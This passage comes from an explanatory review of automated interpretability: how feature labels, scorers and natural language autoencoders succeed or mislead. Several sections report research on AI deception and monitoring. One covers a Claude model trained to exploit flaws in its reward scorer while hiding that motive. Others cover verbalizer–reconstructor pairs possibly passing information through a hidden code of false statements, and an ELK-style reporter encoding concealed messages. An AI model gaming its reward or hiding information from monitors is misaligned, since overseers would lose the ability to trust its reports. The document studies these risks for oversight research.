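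A label may also name just one of a feature's meanings. OpenAI had listed a GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly having a single meaning. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, sorted the texts that strongly activate the neuron into five groups and had a language model label each group separately. The labels included quantities and time periods, personal experiences and opinions, and the words "a" and "an" before certain nouns. The method always makes five groups, so a neuron with five labels may not have five meanings. But nearly all of another neuron's labels mentioned units of time, which suggests that the variety in the first neuron's labels doesn't come only from the method.

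### Weak activations

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), Oikarinen and Weng tested how much an evidence set leaves out when it includes only the strongest activations. They set one neuron at a time to zero in ResNet-50, an older image classifier, and recorded how the classifier's accuracy and loss (how far its predictions are from the right answers) changed on each image. They then added up the sizes of these changes to get the neuron's total effect.

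| Images that activate the neuron most strongly | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

An image in the top 0.2 per cent matters about seven times as much as an average one, but these images are so few that together they account for very little. The figures may somewhat exaggerate the importance of weak activations, because adding up sizes also counts small random changes in either direction. How far the figures apply to SAE features, which are inactive on most inputs, is also unclear.

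The weaker activations can have a different meaning. One neuron responds to snow and skiing when it is highly active, and to dogs at lower levels. A label drawn from the top images would mention only the snow. Oikarinen and Weng instead describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as

predicted activation = w₁ × P(dog) + w₂ × P(pet)

where each P is the probability that the concept is present in the image. Their method adds concepts one at a time, up to ten, and stops when another would improve the prediction too little.

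La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, wrote a separate formula for each range of activation. Oikarinen and Weng object that this produces 15 concepts per neuron, whose interactions are hard to follow. Both methods recover what a short label omits, but they give the reader more to work through.

Language models show a similar pattern. EleutherAI gave Llama 3.1 8B the labels of SAE features from Gemma 2 9B and asked whether each feature was active at the end of a text. Llama found 34 per cent of the active features when the labels were written from the most strongly activating examples, and 42 per cent when they were written from examples across the whole range of activation. It missed weakly active features most often.

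The labels were even less useful for predicting how strongly a feature fired. Among features that were active, the correlation between predicted and true activation was about 0.2. Few labels are written to include this information. A reader can't tell from the label "plural nouns" whether "cats" should activate the feature more than "theorems".

### Running a model on its labels

If labels contained everything important about the features, they could replace part of the network. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried this with one layer of Pythia 160M. They trained a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the output of a block of the network from its input. It had 32,768 features, of which 32 were active at a time. A language model labelled every feature. Llama 3 8B then read each label along with a text and predicted, on a scale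 from zero to ten, how active the feature would be on the last token. Paulo and Belrose rescaled the predictions so that each feature was active about as often as it should be, and fed them back into Pythia.

The transcoder alone made Pythia about as bad at predicting the next token as it had been after a quarter of its training. Replacing the true activations with predictions from labels made it as bad as a version trained on only 10 to 15 per cent of the data. Replacing the block's output with zeros had about the same effect, so the labels had preserved almost no useful information.

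Paulo and Belrose blame false alarms, and the arithmetic supports this explanation. Before rescaling, the predictions were right for about 80 per cent of the inactive features. The other 20 per cent comes to more than 6,500 features wrongly marked as active, when only 32 were active. Even if the predictions had been right for 99 per cent of the inactive features, there would have been ten false alarms for every active feature. Rescaling removed many of the false alarms, but it also marked as inactive some features that the labels had correctly identified as active.

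They conclude that labels need more detail, and suggest showing explainers pairs of very similar features to bring out the differences. But in EleutherAI's experiment with Gemma, giving Llama each label's score from earlier tests raised the share of active features it found from 42 to 58 per cent, with the labels unchanged. Some of the lost performance therefore came from Llama's lack of information about how reliable each label was. A false alarm may also come from a label that is entirely wrong, and the rewriting experiment can't distinguish this from a label that is only too broad.

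### Do more words help?

A proper test of whether longer labels reduce the error would keep the feature, evidence set and explainer fixed, ask for labels of perhaps 3, 10, 30 and 100 words, and measure the error on new texts. Very few experiments come close to this, and only one of those discussed here deliberately varies the word limit for labels that a language model writes.

Mu and Andreas give the clearest example of successful compression, because their method searches for the formula that best fits the neuron. They measure fit by dividing the number of places where the neuron fires and the formula holds by the number where at least one is true. For image neurons, the average fit rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten, then levelled off. For neurons in a model that compares pairs of sentences, it was still rising at 30 concepts. Some improvement was almost guaranteed, since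 the search kept whichever additions raised the fit.

Longer formulas also gave nearly every neuron its own label. With one concept allowed, only 42 per cent of labels were unique, and "pool table" named 15 image neurons. Allowing three concepts raised the share of unique labels to 97 per cent. But the fit was below 0.1 even with ten concepts, so giving each neuron its own label is much easier than describing it well. Some of the extra words only made up for a gap in the vocabulary. One neuron detected vertical rails, which weren't in the list of concepts, so it got the label "cradle or autobus or fire escape".

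Oikarinen and Weng's weighted sums of concepts also improved predictions. On ResNet-50, the correlation between predicted and true activations was 0.38, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method, which gives each neuron a single concept. But that method also used only the strongest activations, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from adding concepts and how much from including weaker activations.

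Kopf and colleagues gave each feature five labels and had a model write texts to fit each one. They then calculated how often the feature was more active on these texts than on ordinary ones, with 0.5 meaning no better than chance. For GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of the five labels averaged 0.85, compared with 0.64 for OpenAI's single label. But the best of five labels will score well partly by luck. When they gave neurons five labels belonging to other neurons, the best still averaged 0.65, so the real gain is 0.20. SAE features showed no such gain. The best of five scored 0.57 on GPT-2 Small and 0.54 on Gemma, while another method's single descriptions scored 0.57 and 0.58. Kopf and colleagues left varying the number of labels to future work. They also scored each label separately, so their results don't show how well someone could predict a feature after reading all five.

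*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. Zhang and Wang asked for labels of 15, 30 and 60 words for the same 2,240 features from 28 SAEs. A judge model then read each label and ranked three new examples by activation. Guessing would give the right order one time in six. The last column compares the quarter of features that account for the largest share of activation with the rest.

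| Words requested | Words written, on average | Correct orderings | Most active quarter, compared with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 23 | 57.3% | 4.5 points lower |
| 30 | 29 | 58.9% | 4.1 points lower |
| 60 | 35 | 60.2% | 4.8 points lower |

Adding 12 words to a label removed only about 7 per cent of the errors. Zhang and Wang wanted to check whether longer labels would let the most active quarter of features catch up with the rest. Those features never caught up, so shortness doesn't explain why they get worse labels. A better explainer doesn't seem to solve the problem either. On six of Zhang and Wang's SAEs, the most active quarter still scored lower when GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the labels, and the gap was wider when it also judged them.

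The experiment provides little evidence about very short labels. The explainer exceeded the lowest word limit and stopped well short of the highest, so the experiment effectively compared 23-word labels with 35-word ones. McCann's labels average three words. Expanding "plural nouns" to "plural nouns in algebra" might improve a label much more than anything an explainer can add after its twentieth word, but nobody has tested this across many features. The errors that remain at 35 words could come from expectations, thin evidence, incoherent features or the judge.

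Gains of two or three points also need careful checking. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) found that the average detection score for features of Pythia 160M ranged from 0.655 to 0.688 depending on which collection of texts was used. Scores for individual features varied far more. Zhang and Wang kept the same features throughout, which removes one source of noise. Anyone repeating the test would also need a scoring method that ignores rewording, because lengthening a label also changes its wording. In van der Ben and colleagues' experiments, detection scores stayed fairly stable when a label was paraphrased, but fuzzing scores did not.

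## How expectations get into labels

If labels still contain errors when they are long enough, some of those errors may come from beliefs about what a feature should look like. These beliefs can influence every step of labeling, even if nobody intends it. A researcher picks the texts, an explainer describes them in its usual way or in the style of labels it has seen, and a scorer determines which descriptions are kept.

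### The choice of texts

Researchers who collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly often assume that these texts are typical of the feature, and that the dataset they came from is typical of the language. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that both assumptions can fail. They studied BERT, an older language model from Google. In one dataset, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly looked like song titles. In another, they described events with dates, and the pattern changed again in other data. Anyone using only one dataset could have given the neuron a simple, convincing label that missed the other patterns. On average, annotators found 2.5 patterns per neuron.

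Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the datasets, each of which covers a narrow slice of English sentences, and partly to how BERT arranges sentences. BERT represents a sentence as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where sentences with similar content tend to lie close together. The sentences furthest in a given direction are therefore often near each other and similar in content, whether or not the model uses that direction, and directions picked at random looked as meaningful as the neurons.

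The changing labels suggest thin evidence more than expectation. Song titles did activate the neuron, and an explainer with no preconceptions would have mentioned them if it had seen nothing else. Pooling the texts from all the datasets could help show whether expectations also played a part. A compressor would then describe several patterns or look for one that covered them all, while an explainer that relied on expectations might keep to song titles. Bolukbasi and colleagues separately raise the concern that their annotators may have seen patterns that weren't there. That would be a case of expectation, because the patterns would come from the annotators and not from the texts.

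A label's score won't show that the dataset was too narrow if the test texts come from the same dataset. OpenAI similarly warned that its neuron labels describe correlations and could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text even when they score well. Some features barely appear in a given dataset. When Paulo and colleagues ran Gemma 2 9B on 10 million tokens, 15 per cent of the features in its larger SAEs never fired, compared with only 1 per cent on a dataset closer to the training data.

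The language of the texts matters too. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, took features of Gemma 3 27B that fired on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian translation of it. All had labels that named a topic or meaning, such as "political leaders". Karne then tried the same sentences in Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. In one of the later layers, the features failed to fire in 7.3 per cent of cases when the English was reworded and in 15.4 per cent when the Russian was. For Serbian, the figure was 25.6 per cent in Latin script and 34.6 per cent in Cyrillic. The English and Russian figures are low partly because Karne chose features that fired in those languages. But the two Serbian versions differ only in their alphabet, so meaning can't explain the gap between them.

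Labels from two explainers, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite, gave nearly the same results, and Karne found a sample of them largely accurate on the texts that most strongly activated the features. Too little evidence is again the likelier explanation, since an explainer that had seen Serbian texts might have mentioned the limitation. Readers can still bring an expectation to the label, because most people would assume that "political leaders" includes leaders in Serbian news.

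Showing the explainer a wider sample of activations only partly solves the problem. Paulo and colleagues found that sampling evenly from the whole range can produce labels that are too broad to mean much. When the texts have little in common, a vague, familiar idea may be the easiest label to write. The "buff" feature's second label, which includes "spatial or temporal separation", could have arisen this way.

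### The explainer's habits of description

Explainers have different priors and linguistic habits, and according to Kim and colleagues, they often write contradictory labels for the same feature. These habits presumably come from ordinary writing, in which people say what a passage is about far more often than they comment on its spelling or spacing. Explainers might therefore prefer labels based on meaning and miss surface patterns such as a shared sequence of letters.

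There is little direct evidence for this preference. Of the 233 features that Kim and colleagues checked, 16 had labels that missed a surface pattern and 11 had labels that missed a context such as topic or tone. The difference is small, and we can't tell much from it without knowing how many of the 233 features had each kind of pattern.

*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) reports a much larger gap, but for a model that, unlike an ordinary explainer, receives only a feature's direction and no example texts. The table shows how often this model failed on different kinds of feature.

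| What the feature depends on | Features | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Position of whitespace | 37 | 56.8% |
| A repeated sequence of tokens | 44 | 40.9% |
| Formatting of digits | 47 | 40.4% |
| Position of punctuation | 104 | 18.3% |
| None of the listed mechanisms | 1,588 | 8.4% |

The kind of token on which a feature fires most strongly made no clear difference. The model failed on 10.6 per cent of features that peak on punctuation, a digit or whitespace, and on 11.7 per cent of the others. It missed the structure around the token. A language model that read 16 passages for each feature closed most of the gap, so the direction alone probably didn't convey that structure. This lack of information gives no reason to think that an explainer given texts would favour meaning over form.

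Even if the explainer were shown to miss spelling patterns, expectation might not be the cause. The explainer reads tokens, not letters, so the "buff" in "Buffon" and the "buff" in "rebuffs" may fall inside unrelated tokens. A person would see the shared letters at once, but the explainer could miss them even without any expectation about what the feature represents.

The two false or misleading labels that He and colleagues describe suggest a different habit, generalising. A feature for the Dart programming language was labelled "web development", and a feature for the word "Hates" in film titles was labelled "third-person singular verbs". The second label describes grammar, so a preference for meaning can't explain it. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* also reports that labels tend to be too broad, although a shortage of words could produce the same result.

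Language models may also find connections too readily. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, tests that psychologists use on people. In one test, the models read 39 statements about two animal communities. The larger community behaved well in 18 of 26 statements and the smaller in 9 of 13, which is the same proportion. When asked to choose a teammate from one community, most models picked the larger one significantly more often than chance. People showed a weaker preference for it.

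Picking the larger community isn't necessarily a mistake, though. If every possible rate of good behaviour is treated as equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives an estimate of 19/28, or 68 per cent, for the larger community and 10/15, or 67 per cent, for the smaller one. The larger sample moves the estimate further from its starting point of 50 per cent. A forced choice can turn this small difference into a consistent preference. Another test is closer to what explainers do. Mai and colleagues asked models to rate how strongly ambiguous events were connected, and the models tended to construct causal stories from them. An explainer with the same tendency would find a theme in the texts of an incoherent feature. But the tests did not involve feature labels, so the size of the effect on labels is unknown.

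### Worked examples and earlier labels

The worked examples in a prompt show the explainer what a label should look like. If every example names a topic, the explainer may name one too, even for a feature that fires on line breaks.

Training on earlier labels can have a stronger effect. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) train a verbalizer to reproduce Neuronpedia's labels from the features' directions alone, after using a language model to discard labels that are vague or poorly supported by the example texts. The verbalizer's labels agreed with Neuronpedia's for 56 per cent of one test set of 1,000 new features. A mistaken label that fits the example texts could pass the filter, enter the training data and later count as a success when the verbalizer repeats it. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't establish correctness. Verbalizers first trained on summaries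 of texts could similarly pick up a summariser's habits.

### Scorers that share the explainer's beliefs

Paulo and colleagues suggest using scores to filter out bad labels and to train explainers. Labels that the scorer wrongly approves would survive the filter, and explainers would learn to write more like them. In one comparison, Kim and colleagues sorted features by their scores and a few other statistics, without human judgement. This method classified 58 per cent of the incoherent features as well explained. The cut-off was meant for a first screening, and a stricter one would have passed fewer of them.

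A scorer that shares the explainer's associations can approve the explainer's mistakes. Suppose an explainer associates equations with reasoning, and so labels the invented algebra feature "mathematical reasoning". Only 30 of the 100 firing texts contain any reasoning, so a scorer that applied the label literally would reject the other 70. A scorer with the same association as the explainer would also accept the exercise headings and lists of topics, and its predictions would match the true activations. The test would reveal the mistake only if it included texts where the association gives the wrong answer, such as a proof on which the feature does not fire. Kim and colleagues use Llama 3.1 70B both as one of their explainers and as their scorer. They note that a model may favour its own labels, but expect this to happen less with yes-or-no questions than when the model is asked to judge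 quality.

Silent texts chosen at random would rarely include such a proof. In the invented example, "mathematical reasoning" covers 120 of the 9,900 silent texts, so a random draw of five would include any of them only 6 per cent of the time. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* looks for silent sentences that closely resemble the firing ones and finds that these refute labels more effectively.

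### High scores without reading the label

The way a test is built can reveal its answers. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small. In these runs, language-model scorers judge whether the marked tokens fit the label. Chen compared the scorers with a rule that ignores both the label and the words of the text, and answers "yes" if the centre token is marked and "no" otherwise. The rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the scorers.

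The cue comes from the way the software prepares the texts:

1. It cuts each firing text to 17 tokens around the strongest activation. In 91.3 per cent of these texts, the peak is on the centre token.
2. It marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 times the highest in the text, which nearly always includes the centre.
3. It also needs marks on the silent texts, which have no peak, so it chooses their positions with a random number generator.
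4. It restarts the generator from the same point each time, so the marks fall in the same places in every silent text for a feature, and almost never on the centre token.

The stored runs do not include the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. If the positions in silent texts were truly random, a mark would land on the centre about one time in five, since these texts average 3.6 marks among 17 tokens. The rule would then score only 0.880 and beat the scorers on only 523 of the 1,001 runs. A rule that uses only the number of marks avoids this uncertainty and scores 0.969. Firing texts average 1.9 marks, compared with 3.6 for silent texts.

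Other test sets contain similar cues. The last row of the table is based on OpenAI's neuron data, where each neuron's five most strongly activating texts come first in the file.

| Test set | Rule based on | Measure | Rule | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, 500 GPT-2 small features | Whether the centre is marked | Balanced accuracy | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, 12 Gemma 2 2B features | Number of marks | Balanced accuracy | 0.981 | 0.794 |
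| OpenAI, 400 GPT-2 XL neurons | Whether the text is one of the first five | Correlation | 0.227 | 0.160 |

GPT-4 did not see the order of OpenAI's texts when it scored the labels, so it can't have used that cue. The result still matters because the rule gives every token in a text the same prediction, and so gets its score without locating the active token. A label that conveys only the general topic of the texts where the neuron fires could get credit the same way, even if it is wrong about which words make the neuron fire.

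The scorers in the fuzzing runs showed no sign of using the centre cue. Chen looked for items where the cue and the correct answer disagree, and found 16 for each of three scorers in a set of 50 features. In 11 of them, the feature fired but the centre was unmarked, and in the other 5, the feature did not fire but the centre was marked. A scorer that followed the cue would have got all 16 wrong. The three scorers accepted 9, 9 and 10 of the 11 texts where the feature fired, and all three rejected the 5 where it did not. Sixteen items are too few to rule out a weak influence from the cue. It is also unclear whether the scorers used the number of marks, because they tended to do better on features where the counting rule did better.

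To check whether a scorer can do well without such cues, Chen cut 64-token passages from ordinary web text so that the peak could fall anywhere. A commercial model called Jev then predicted every token's activation for 49 features. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it was given the real label, and 0.013 when it was given a label from another feature. The best rule based only on position scored 0.015. Jev was clearly using the labels, but this test is easy to pass. On a feature that fires in algebra, an expected label such as "mathematical reasoning" would also beat a random one.

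Cues like these can make scoring less effective at filtering out wrong labels, because a scorer that relied on them would give a wrong label the same score as a right one. They do not show that labels are fitted to expectations. The centre rule does not favour familiar labels over odd ones, so if scorers did follow it, the surviving labels would reflect whatever the explainer tends to write.

The danger is greater when someone trains a model on the flawed data. Chen trained a small scorer on Neuronpedia's stored texts, and its predictions for new features had a correlation of 0.526 with the true activations. The same model trained without labels reached 0.438, or 83 per cent of that score. On the passages of ordinary web text, the correlation for the scorer trained with labels fell to 0.193. Chen also found that in delphi, EleutherAI's labelling software, 10 of the 50 test texts for each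 feature had already appeared in the explainer's prompt, so a label that merely fits those texts can get credit for predicting them.

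## Changing the label writer's starting guesses

Researchers can test whether a label came from the activations or from the label writer's expectations, which a score can't show, by changing the expectations and checking whether the label changes too. They teach one copy of the label writer to make sensible guesses and another to make strange ones, then train both on the same activations. If the two copies then write nearly the same descriptions, the content probably comes from the activations. Any remaining difference comes from the starting guesses.

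The two copies share tendencies from before the experiment, so they may agree on something false. They may also produce different statements about the same activation that are both true. It therefore helps to check which statements are true.

Unlike explainers that only follow a prompt, verbalizers go through a stage of training that researchers could alter in this way. The clearest version of the experiment therefore concerns verbalizers' descriptions of whole activation vectors.

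### How a natural language autoencoder works

In May 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a way to train a verbalizer when nobody knows the correct descriptions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, set out the main steps:

1. Run the target model on a text and record the activation vector h on one token, usually at a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
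2. Give h to the verbalizer, a copy of the target model. The vector takes the place of one token in a fixed prompt, and the verbalizer writes a few short passages about it.
3. Give only these passages to the reconstructor, a copy of the target model's layers up to the one that produced h. It outputs a new vector, ĥ.
4. Reward the verbalizer for descriptions that bring ĥ close to h, and adjust the reconstructor so that ĥ comes closer still.

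They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation and E is an average over many activations. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstructor did no better than always guessing h̄. The Claude versions reached 0.6 to 0.8. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction.

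This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even to be in English. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began with plain copies of the target model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as the variance explained rose. They therefore added a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads a text that stops at a random point and lists what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer then learns to produce Claude's list from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 before the main training begins.

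Claude is given only the text, never the activation. For a passage of Korean history that broke off at "the Annals of the Jos", it wrote that the name of the Joseon dynasty had to be completed and that the style was that of a formal chronicle. These are sensible guesses from the text, so the warm start trains the verbalizer to behave like the human simulator, with Claude as the observer and the text as the camera picture. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and adds unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. They also penalise the verbalizer during the main training if its writing moves too far from what it learned in the warm start. At the end of that training, the verbalizer still wrote short paragraphs with topic headings, as Claude had.

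They checked whether the verbalizer and reconstructor had developed a hidden code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and this drop didn't grow during training. Summarising the descriptions in two or three sentences lowered it substantially, as did a rewrite that removed contradictory claims. Both changes remove information, so the larger drop isn't evidence of a code. The checks make it unlikely that the pair relies on particular words or their order, but they can't rule out a code made of false statements, because a false statement keeps its meaning when paraphrased or translated.

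### A love of Carthage

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that Zhang and Turner changed only the descriptions in the warm start. They used Anthropic's code on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with 20,000 documents instead of Anthropic's 100,000. With Claude's ordinary guesses, they reached an FVE of 0.70, compared with Anthropic's 0.75.

In their simplest experiment, they ended every one of Claude's descriptions with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", adapted from the Roman senator Cato. Qwen is very unlikely to hold this view, so the sentence could come only from the warm start. The verbalizer learned to add it to every description, but the sentence disappeared within the first 100 of the 780 steps of main training.

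They then asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the descriptions so that it would be hard to remove. One description, for example, compared the momentum of a list to Carthage's merchant networks. The share of the verbalizer's descriptions that mentioned Carthage fell to 9 per cent after 100 steps and 0.6 per cent after 200. At the end, 1,000 descriptions contained 2 mentions, one of them about Carthage College and neither affectionate.

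The likely reason is that descriptions were limited to 150 tokens. A sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping the reconstructor, and a metaphor takes more words than a plain statement of the same thing. So the mentions of Carthage probably disappeared because they were useless, not necessarily because they were false. A false statement that varied with the text might be useful enough to stay.

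### A verbalizer that starts with falsehoods

Zhang and Turner tested this by telling Claude to write nonsense that was related to each text but entirely false. For an advertisement for a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that they came from Portuguese fishing villages in the fourteenth century. Some details were still true, including the last words of the text, which Claude almost always quoted correctly (in this example, "wheat").

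They trained one verbalizer on these descriptions and another on ordinary ones. Claude Opus 4.8 then split the verbalizers' descriptions of 1,000 new texts into separate claims and judged whether each was true of the text, giving partial credit generously.

| Warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE at the end | True claims after warm start | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
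| False statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The verbalizer that began with falsehoods ended up reconstructing nearly as well as the ordinary one, although 99.3 per cent of its claims were still untrue. The gap in accuracy between the two fell from about 21 percentage points to 7, almost entirely because the ordinary verbalizer became less accurate. If the reward had favoured true descriptions, both verbalizers should have become more accurate.

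The two verbalizers had more in common than their shares of true claims suggest. One test text described a gym exercise and broke off in the middle of a word, at "exer". The ordinary verbalizer wrote about the marketing of exercise for rehabilitation, and the other about a book on the same subject. Both quoted "exer" correctly and mentioned the upper and lower body, but invented most of the details. So the final token and the general subject seem to come from the activation regardless of the starting guesses, while the guesses affect how many of the specific claims are true.

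The penalty for moving away from the warm start may explain some of the lasting difference. Zhang and Turner used Anthropic's code, which presumably kept this penalty. The penalty would hold one verbalizer close to false statements and the other close to ordinary guesses. Longer training or a weaker penalty might bring them closer together, but the slow, unsteady rise from 0.08 to 0.7 per cent gives little reason to expect this.

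Qwen2.5-7B is also small and old. Anthropic's verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 makes true claims far more often, especially about the general theme of a text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. They also tested whether descriptions contained information that ought to be in the activation. Scores on these tests rose as reconstruction improved, though sometimes only slightly (from 83 to 86 per cent on one classification test). Training for reconstruction can therefore make descriptions more informative without making their individual claims more accurate.

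### Why false descriptions work

Zhang and Turner offer two explanations. One is that most of the useful information in the false descriptions comes from a few true fragments. The false descriptions still quoted the last words of the text, and earlier research had found that removing the final paragraph of a description, which deals with the last token, ruined the reconstruction, while removing the other two paragraphs hardly changed it. When Zhang and Turner trained a verbalizer on only the last paragraph of Claude's ordinary descriptions, it reached an FVE of 0.67.

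The other explanation is that the false claims act as a code. Claude's false claims may follow a pattern, so that Portuguese fishing villages tend to appear when the text is about Latin American crafts. The reconstructor could learn this pattern and get useful information from a false claim. Zhang and Turner compare this to subliminal learning, in which a model trained on numbers generated by another model also picks up that model's preference for a particular animal.

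An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gives some support to both explanations. They deleted single claims from the descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, as the first explanation predicts. But deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones, so related falsehoods seem to carry some information. Both trends were noisy. Repeating the deletions on the verbalizer that started with falsehoods would be more informative, because if deleting its false claims barely worsened the reconstruction, there would be no need to assume that they form a code.

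Some evidence also suggests that verbalizers and reconstructors don't depend on a private language. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Anurin found that one model's reconstructor can use descriptions from another model's verbalizer, although the switch does as much harm as undoing 20 to 60 per cent of the gain from the main training. The descriptions mostly summarised the input and relied heavily on invented quotations. A code specific to one pair would not work after the switch, but a code that both pairs had learned from similar warm starts might.

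Slava Chalnev, who independently invented a similar method, describes the same weakness in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*. His verbalizer's outputs were often plausible, but they left out a lot and were usually guesses about the surrounding text.

### Words that the starting guesses could not supply

Starting guesses don't explain everything that verbalizers write. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes tests on models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. Each of four base models had three such versions, one each for "moon", "ship" and "snow". The verbalizers had learned only from the base models, so both the altered weights and the behaviour were new to them, but they still named the secret word at 14 to 27 per cent of the positions tested.

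The model never says the word, so this result can't be fully explained by the common objection that verbalizers may simply recover the text the model is reading. The verbalizer might still have inferred "moon" from hints about the night sky, as a person might. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used a stricter method. They gave a verbalizer the difference between the altered model's activations and the original model's, which should remove much of what both take from the text. This revealed the secret word for most of the altered models, and further training on such differences improved the results on models not used in that training.

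The content of a description may also come from the verbalizer's own knowledge. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Anthropic reports that an automated investigator found the hidden motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with a verbalizer, and in less than 3 per cent without one. The verbalizer's training texts never mentioned the flaws, but it started as a copy of the altered model, so it already had some knowledge of them and could have used it when describing an activation. The verbalizers in the secret-word experiments learned from the unaltered models and had no such knowledge, so those experiments are better evidence that a description can come from the activation.

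### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld used their example about softening bad news to show that a false clause need not lower the score. They conclude that good reconstruction can never establish that a description is correct, only that it identifies the right activation. In another of their examples, taken from earlier research, Claude is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model first represents Texas, then answers "Austin". "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first gives any idea of how the model got there. If a reconstructor recovered only Texas from either phrase, both would score the same.

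"Compressed Labels and Expected Labels" applies this to the deletion experiment too. A related falsehood may help because its words lie near the right area of activation space, and true claims may help most because they usually lie nearest. The deleted claims were all about the text, not about what the model was doing with it. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about clauses such as "the model is deciding to soften bad news", which people reading a description for signs of deception would care about most.

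Anthropic's best reply comes from experiments in which researchers edited a description and used the edit to change the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". At the end of that line, the verbalizer's description already mentioned a rabbit, the model's usual rhyme. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", and put both versions through the reconstructor. If Δ is the new vector minus the old one, they changed the model's activation at that point to

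h + α‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the change. At sufficient strength the model stopped using "rabbit", and about half the time it produced a rhyme on "mouse" or "house". This shows that the reconstructor gives the edited words roughly their ordinary meaning. But the edit might simply have made the model more likely to write "mouse", whether or not it had been planning a rhyme.

Another edit did not name the desired answer. The model's instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference at a single token. This produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured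 what the model believed about its situation before it chose a number. They warn that the behaviour is brittle and that the experiment doesn't seem to work through Anthropic's public service.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affects the choice, but not that this makes it a belief. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as if someone had told it that even numbers bring a penalty. The original activation could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, and the same steering might work on any of them. They make a similar point about descriptions that mention a safety test. These became more common when Anthropic steered the model towards awareness of being tested, and tended to become less common when Anthropic made the tests more realistic. An activation that tracked only how artificial a prompt looked could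 produce the same pattern.

The steering experiments are still stronger evidence than a reconstruction score, because editing the words changes what the target model does. They show that some words in these descriptions correspond to something the model uses, even if the wording describes it wrongly. The same edits on Zhang and Turner's false-start verbalizer could show whether its falsehoods are a code. Someone could change "Portuguese" to "Japanese" in its description of the workshop and steer Qwen with the difference. If Qwen began to write about Japan, the word would have its ordinary meaning for the reconstructor, but if Qwen moved to an unrelated subject, the word would be part of a code.

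### Compression as a remedy for the human simulator

Entrants in the Alignment Research Center's contest had proposed something close to a natural language autoencoder to get honest answers about the diamond. They would reward the reporter if its answers helped another AI guess the predictor's activations. A human simulator's answers don't distinguish a safe diamond from a well-hidden theft, so they should be less useful than a direct translator's.

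The Alignment Research Center's first counterexample is a reporter that hides information in its phrasing. The reporter could also answer arbitrarily whenever people are unsure of the truth, and encode its message in the pattern of answers. Removing the phrasing and requiring consistent answers would make this harder. The Center then imagines a reporter that encodes its message by choosing among the worlds that people would consider possible, using facts that don't affect the other answers, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The Center counts this as an additional pessimistic assumption, since a reporter may not be able to do it efficiently.

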